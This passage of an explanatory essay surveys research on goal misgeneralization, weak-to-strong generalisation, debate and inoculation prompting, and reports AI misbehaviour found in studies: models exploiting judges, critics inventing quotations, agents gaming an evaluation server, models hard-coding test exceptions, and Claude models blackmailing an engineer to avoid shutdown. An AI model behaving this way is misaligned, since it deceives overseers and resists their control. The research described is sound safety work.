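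In another maze experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, so its preference for colour must have come from the learner.

A learning system could also detect that its data fit two goals and have a person choose the intended one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind, developed by the company Aligned AI, in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with random coin positions, but a program that only moved right got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental. With the new method, the agent explored 50 of the changed levels without reward. The method then produced two theories of what the reward had been for, and a person chose between them by looking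 at two pictures. After further training on the chosen theory, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two theories, without human input, got it in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

Aligned AI also made HappyFaces, a benchmark that closely resembles the running example and is described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Every labelled image of a smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it, and every labelled image of an unsmiling face has "SAD". The labels therefore fit both a classifier that recognises expressions and one that reads words. The learner also gets unlabelled images, in some of which the face and word conflict, such as a smile with "SAD". It has to produce both classifiers, and a person can then show which one is intended by labelling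 one conflicting image. When 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting, Aligned AI's best method scored 0.925, while mostly random behaviour can score 0.75.

The benchmark is easier than the real problem in two ways. The learner knows to look for exactly two classifiers, whereas a real set of labels may fit many concepts. Also, anyone can see whether a face is smiling, so a grader can correctly label the images that distinguish the two classifiers. But if the two theories are "the people are happy" and "a grader would think the people are happy", the only images that distinguish them are those that graders get wrong, so asking a grader about one of them would select the wrong theory.

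### Learning from a weaker teacher

The mistakes of a weak teacher don't always carry over to a stronger student. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to study this, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A small model stands in for human graders and labels examples, and researchers then train a larger model on its labels. They know the correct answers, so they can measure how far the larger model improves on its teacher:

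performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student's full capability − teacher)

Suppose a teacher gets 60% of answers right, and a student gets 70% when trained on the teacher's labels but could get 80% with correct ones. The student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own potential accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that strong students can outperform their weak teachers on some tasks despite flawed labels. A natural explanation is that the student learned much of the task in pretraining, so the right answers are easier for it to learn than the teacher's mistakes.

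Later work tries to make better use of the weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the strong model to estimate whether it can already answer a question, and leaves out weak labels that might do harm. This worked better than using every weak label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and adjusts each one's weight during training. The strong model usually gave most weight to the best teacher, although it had no information about the teachers' performance.

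The largest reported gain came from AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for another five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production.

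The agents also had access to an evaluation server, so they could keep whichever methods scored best. This is itself a search for high scores, and Anthropic found that the agents sometimes gamed the task in ways it hadn't anticipated. The scores can't be calculated without correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for questions that no person can judge.

A small model may also be a poor stand-in for people. Many of its mistakes probably come from a lack of ability, and a larger model may have no simple way to describe them. But a model trained on human writing has seen many human mistakes, so it could more easily learn that people fall for staged smiles than learn a small model's errors. If so, these experiments would make learning the intended concept from flawed human labels look easier than it is.

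### Whether debate gives better labels

Developers can also try to improve the labels by helping the grader. In a *debate*, one model gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects a weak judge from a stronger model. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model played both roles, and was rewarded for convincing the judge that its answer was right or that the answer it criticised was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

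Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts closely tracked the correct answers for much longer, and the model kept most of its improvement.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
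|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Without correct answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

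The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other player had misread the question. Letting the first player reply improved the results, even though the replies were also full of aggressive rhetoric.

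Earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues cite work in which debates between skilled people helped judges but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In another experiment from 2026, training with debate made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

Debate improves labels only if the critic can make the judge see a mistake. A critic might point out a clenched fist in the photograph of the smiling couple. If nothing in the photograph reveals the quarrel, the critic would have to know about it from somewhere else, and the judge would need a reason to believe the critic. Kenton and colleagues found this difficult even in mathematics, where a judge can check each step. They trained the critic separately, using the correct answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions well. But when they rewarded it for bringing the judge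 to the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

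## When the learned concept could come to guide behaviour

A model may represent happiness very well and still choose its actions for some other reason. Training on the happy scenes has worked only if the model aims at happiness when it chooses actions. Labels affect those choices only by making some behaviours more likely and others less likely.

### Too narrow or too broad

Tyre wanted an AI that gets bad ratings for stabbing, shooting and freezing people to learn respect for their bodily autonomy, rather than a narrower aversion to those three acts or a broader desire to satisfy the rating process. Of these, only respect for bodily autonomy would stop the AI from locking its raters into Wentworth's mechanical suits if it later got the chance. An aversion to the three acts doesn't cover the suits, and a desire to satisfy the rating process would give the AI a strong reason to build them.

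Adding more forbidden acts to the list doesn't help much. An AI with a goal and only specific aversions will take the best route that isn't forbidden, and a capable AI will find routes that nobody thought to forbid. To prevent this, its motives have to be fairly abstract. But the more abstractly it interprets its ratings, the closer its interpretation gets to their actual cause, which is the rating process.

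In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre points out that this argument relies on the AI using its intelligence to form its motives as well as its beliefs. That may not happen. A child told off for shouting may work out that the parents wanted to sleep, and still grow up disliking shouting without caring much about anyone's sleep. Likewise, an AI could know exactly why it received each rating and keep a simpler motive.

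### The motive that forms first

Tyre's main hope was that a simple motive, such as not hurting people, would form before the AI knew enough to pursue ratings, and would then persist. Tyre also expected ratings to reinforce a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good, so that the AI would have some real concern for people, which would count against plans like the suits.

However, Wentworth argues that pursuing ratings gets more reward wherever the two motives differ in training. Those cases weaken the early motive relative to the pursuit of ratings, and the other cases do not reverse this. Tyre accepted that with enough training this effect might completely reshape the AI's motives, but was not convinced that it would.

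Training runs do end, though, and in the simple policy-gradient model used earlier, an AI that rarely aims at ratings at first changes very slowly. An early motive could therefore outlast a long training run even if the pressure against it continues throughout. This is less reassuring for language models, which know about raters before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner has acknowledged. To give the intended motive a head start in such a model, developers would have to strengthen it before reinforcement learning too.

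The simple model also assumes that a correctly rated answer favours neither motive. That may not be true if something has made the model being trained think about its grader more than usual.

### Good answers with bad reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. The researchers used coding problems that came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a model can pass them all only by writing in an exception for that case, which the researchers called a hack.

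They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the problems and pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases. It hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model judge and their own inspection to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 answers. They trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce these answers and the reasoning before them, leaving out the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

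The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before training. When the researchers trained a copy on honest answers without changing the prompt, it hacked less often than before, as one would expect.

The reasoning seems to be the cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one case, the model had to write a program to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding an exception to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. The instruction had prompted thoughts like this, and training without the instruction taught the model to have them unprompted.

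Results with other models fit this explanation. Training on the same 146 answers made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hack less. Every model hacked more after this training than after standard training. These results also count against *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated text, as the only explanation. That effect is not expected to carry over between different base models, although it may have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

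Critics suggested that the effect might have come from hacks the judge had missed. Azarbal replied that there were few enough answers for her to check a large number by hand, and that she had removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. Another critic thought the filter might have favoured problems that are difficult to hack. On such a problem, talking about the tests and then answering honestly may be the closest a model can get to hacking, so training on these answers would still push it towards hacking. Azarbal answered that sampling ten times had often produced an honest answer even to problems the model usually hacked.

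Several commenters asked for the training to be repeated on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. If the increase disappeared, that would confirm that the reasoning had caused it.

Turner thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. One commenter objected that this view combines two claims. The first is that training a model on its own written reasoning makes it more likely to write similar reasoning, which is clearly true. The second is that training strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced an answer. This doesn't follow from the first, because the network may have an easier way to produce the same words. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly than the second.

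In the running example, accurate labels may therefore not be enough. Suppose an AI thinks "graders love smiles" and then describes a picnic where everyone really is happy. The grader correctly marks it "happy", and the AI becomes more likely to think about graders next time. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Azarbal and colleagues used an instruction to produce the bad reasoning, tested only coding problems, and said this mechanism almost certainly isn't why the leading models hack today.

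### Changing the prompt before training

Azarbal and colleagues changed the prompt in a way that made honest answers teach a bad habit. The reverse change, called *recontextualisation*, might make training safer. Developers generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model to give those answers under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. The model learns to behave well even when the prompt seems to allow misbehaviour.

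*Inoculation prompting* is meant for training data that contains misbehaviour. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the misbehaviour, and they remove it when people use the model. In the running example, they could tell the AI to produce whatever the grader will mark "happy", even if the people in the scene are miserable. The AI would still learn to stage smiles, but it might connect this with the instruction and not do it otherwise.

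This may work because the instruction already produces most of the misbehaviour, so training has less effect on the model's defaults. If the model produces a bad answer with probability *p*, one step of training on that answer raises its log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. Without the instruction, *p* might be 1%, which makes this factor 0.99. With an instruction that makes the model misbehave 90% of the time, the factor is only 0.10.

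This predicts that instructions that produce more misbehaviour before training will protect better. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that they generally do. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for hacking coding tests, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for a task based on Reddit arguments, and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in the data. But three instructions made a model very sycophantic and protected it poorly, while a prompt containing a worked example produced no hacking before training and still protected well.

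A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models trained to write insecure code. This training can also make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Instructions that mentioned "malice" prevented almost all of this misbehaviour, but instructions that mentioned being "evil" worked less well. In another experiment, researchers first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. They could then use "You are Bob" as the inoculation prompt when training data contained unwanted Spanish. Because the prompt doesn't mention Spanish, it must work through what the model has learned about Bob.

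The protection is also incomplete. Some of the models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt was "You write secure code". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that teaches a model an invented word for settings in which misbehaviour is expected. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. Telling the model that it was *not* in such a setting often made it misbehave too.

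Finding an instruction that works can also be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many inoculation prompts failed to make models misbehave, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". The paper proposes replacing the prompt with an adapter, a small trainable addition to the network.

These methods limit what the model learns from a bad rating, which could help preserve the intended motive, but they don't correct the rating or give the model that motive. An inoculated AI may also keep the bad motive and act on it only in certain settings.

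### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Developers have tried to strengthen the intended motive more directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the AI learned from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer. Other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

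The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of conversation and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but it also discusses its ethics and values | 29 million | about 3% |
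| More of the same discussion | 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

Kutasov and colleagues produced the third kind of data by adding instructions to the prompt, such as to be honest or to leave important decisions to people, and then removing them before training. This is a form of recontextualisation. They also report that training on well-behaved answers under a "ruthless" prompt, which tells the AI to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, reduced misbehaviour more.

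The first kind of training resembles Tyre's narrow aversions. The AI saw thousands of examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas and learned surprisingly little from them. Even when this training lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the tests, it did not lower it in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

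Training on the advice conversations worked better, although they looked less like the tests. In these conversations, the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. The model trained on them also had the least overall misbehaviour of the experimental models in an automated audit. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

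Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. They suspected that Claude had treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less if the AI in the scenario was named Claude than if it had another name, which supports this idea. Training on the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

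The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for Tyre's hope that an early motive could persist, but it was a weak test, because the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful. It didn't show whether an early motive would survive training that rewarded the model for doing something else. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

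OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of conversations and agents, documents about aligned and misaligned AIs led to little difference in behaviour. Differences in the models, documents and later training could all explain why Anthropic got better results.

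Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised poorly. But their best results came from a few tests on older models, and Lindsey's account makes it harder to treat those results as typical.

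*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. AI agents searched for training methods that reduced ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the agents could search for improvements only because public benchmarks already measured these problems. No such benchmark exists for mistakes that graders don't notice, which are the cases where the rating doesn't match the intended concept.

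It is also unclear which motive these methods strengthen. A grader would give blackmail a very bad rating, so an AI that cares about people and one that cares about ratings both have a reason to avoid it. Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario during pretraining, because Anthropic published it later, but the model might still have guessed that it was being tested. A model can also evidently learn a description of good values without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that, after training on the constitution, a model gave different answers about what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Better training data didn't close this gap, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

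### Pointing the search at the concept

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes skipping the ratings. Developers would find the AI's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, find the process that searches for plans, and rewire that process to aim at the concept. He calls this retargeting the search. If it worked, it wouldn't matter which motive the ratings had favoured.

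The proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and a search process that can accept different targets. Wentworth thinks people have such a process. A colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party, and ship books abroad by Christmas. No one has a separate instinct for each task, so people must have a more general way of working out how to achieve a new goal. He expects capable AIs to have something similar, because a good way to solve a big problem is to divide it into smaller ones and search for a solution to each. Developers would change only the overall goal, and the AI would still set its own smaller ones.

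Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that AIs would work this way. Searching takes a lot of computing power, so an AI might compare only ten plans and choose the best. Coming up with those ten would then be most of the work. If developers changed only how the AI makes the final choice, they would get the best of ten plans that it had designed for some other purpose. Another commenter gave the example of a chess program, whose methods for judging whether a move helps it win would help little if you wanted it to have as many pawns as possible.

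Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a place is a useful guide wherever you want to go. Shah came to accept that an AI could be built as Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search. This is much the same disagreement as the earlier one about habits and plans. If an AI runs mostly on habits, it has little search to retarget, though Wentworth thinks such an AI might also be less dangerous.

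Wentworth admits other difficulties. The AI probably won't have a single concept that matches what the developers want, so they would have to describe the target using the concepts it does have. He guesses that this would be easier for "what the user intends" than for "human values". The developers might have to repeat the retargeting throughout training, beginning while the search is only partly formed. They would also have to specify the right target, which for happiness would mean first deciding between enjoyment and long-term satisfaction. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where aiming at slightly the wrong thing could be fatal.

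Current tools can do part of the first step. Anthropic's Jacobian lens identifies concepts a language model represents partway through its calculations by estimating how activity at that point tends to affect what the model writes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. If such a tool found "happiness" while an AI was planning a picnic, developers would know that the AI was representing happiness, but not whether it was aiming for it. The AI might instead be using the concept to predict what the grader will say.

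Researchers can also interfere with a concept, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of a grader. But weakening one influence is much easier than finding a general planning process, giving it a new target, and making sure nothing else in the network still steers behaviour toward the old one.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind, where the team now concentrates on solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and finding its causes. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is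 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

Retargeting wouldn't require a complete understanding of a network, so these changes don't rule it out. But developers would have to read the target itself to check that the retargeting had worked, because an AI that still aimed at ratings could produce the same happy scenes.
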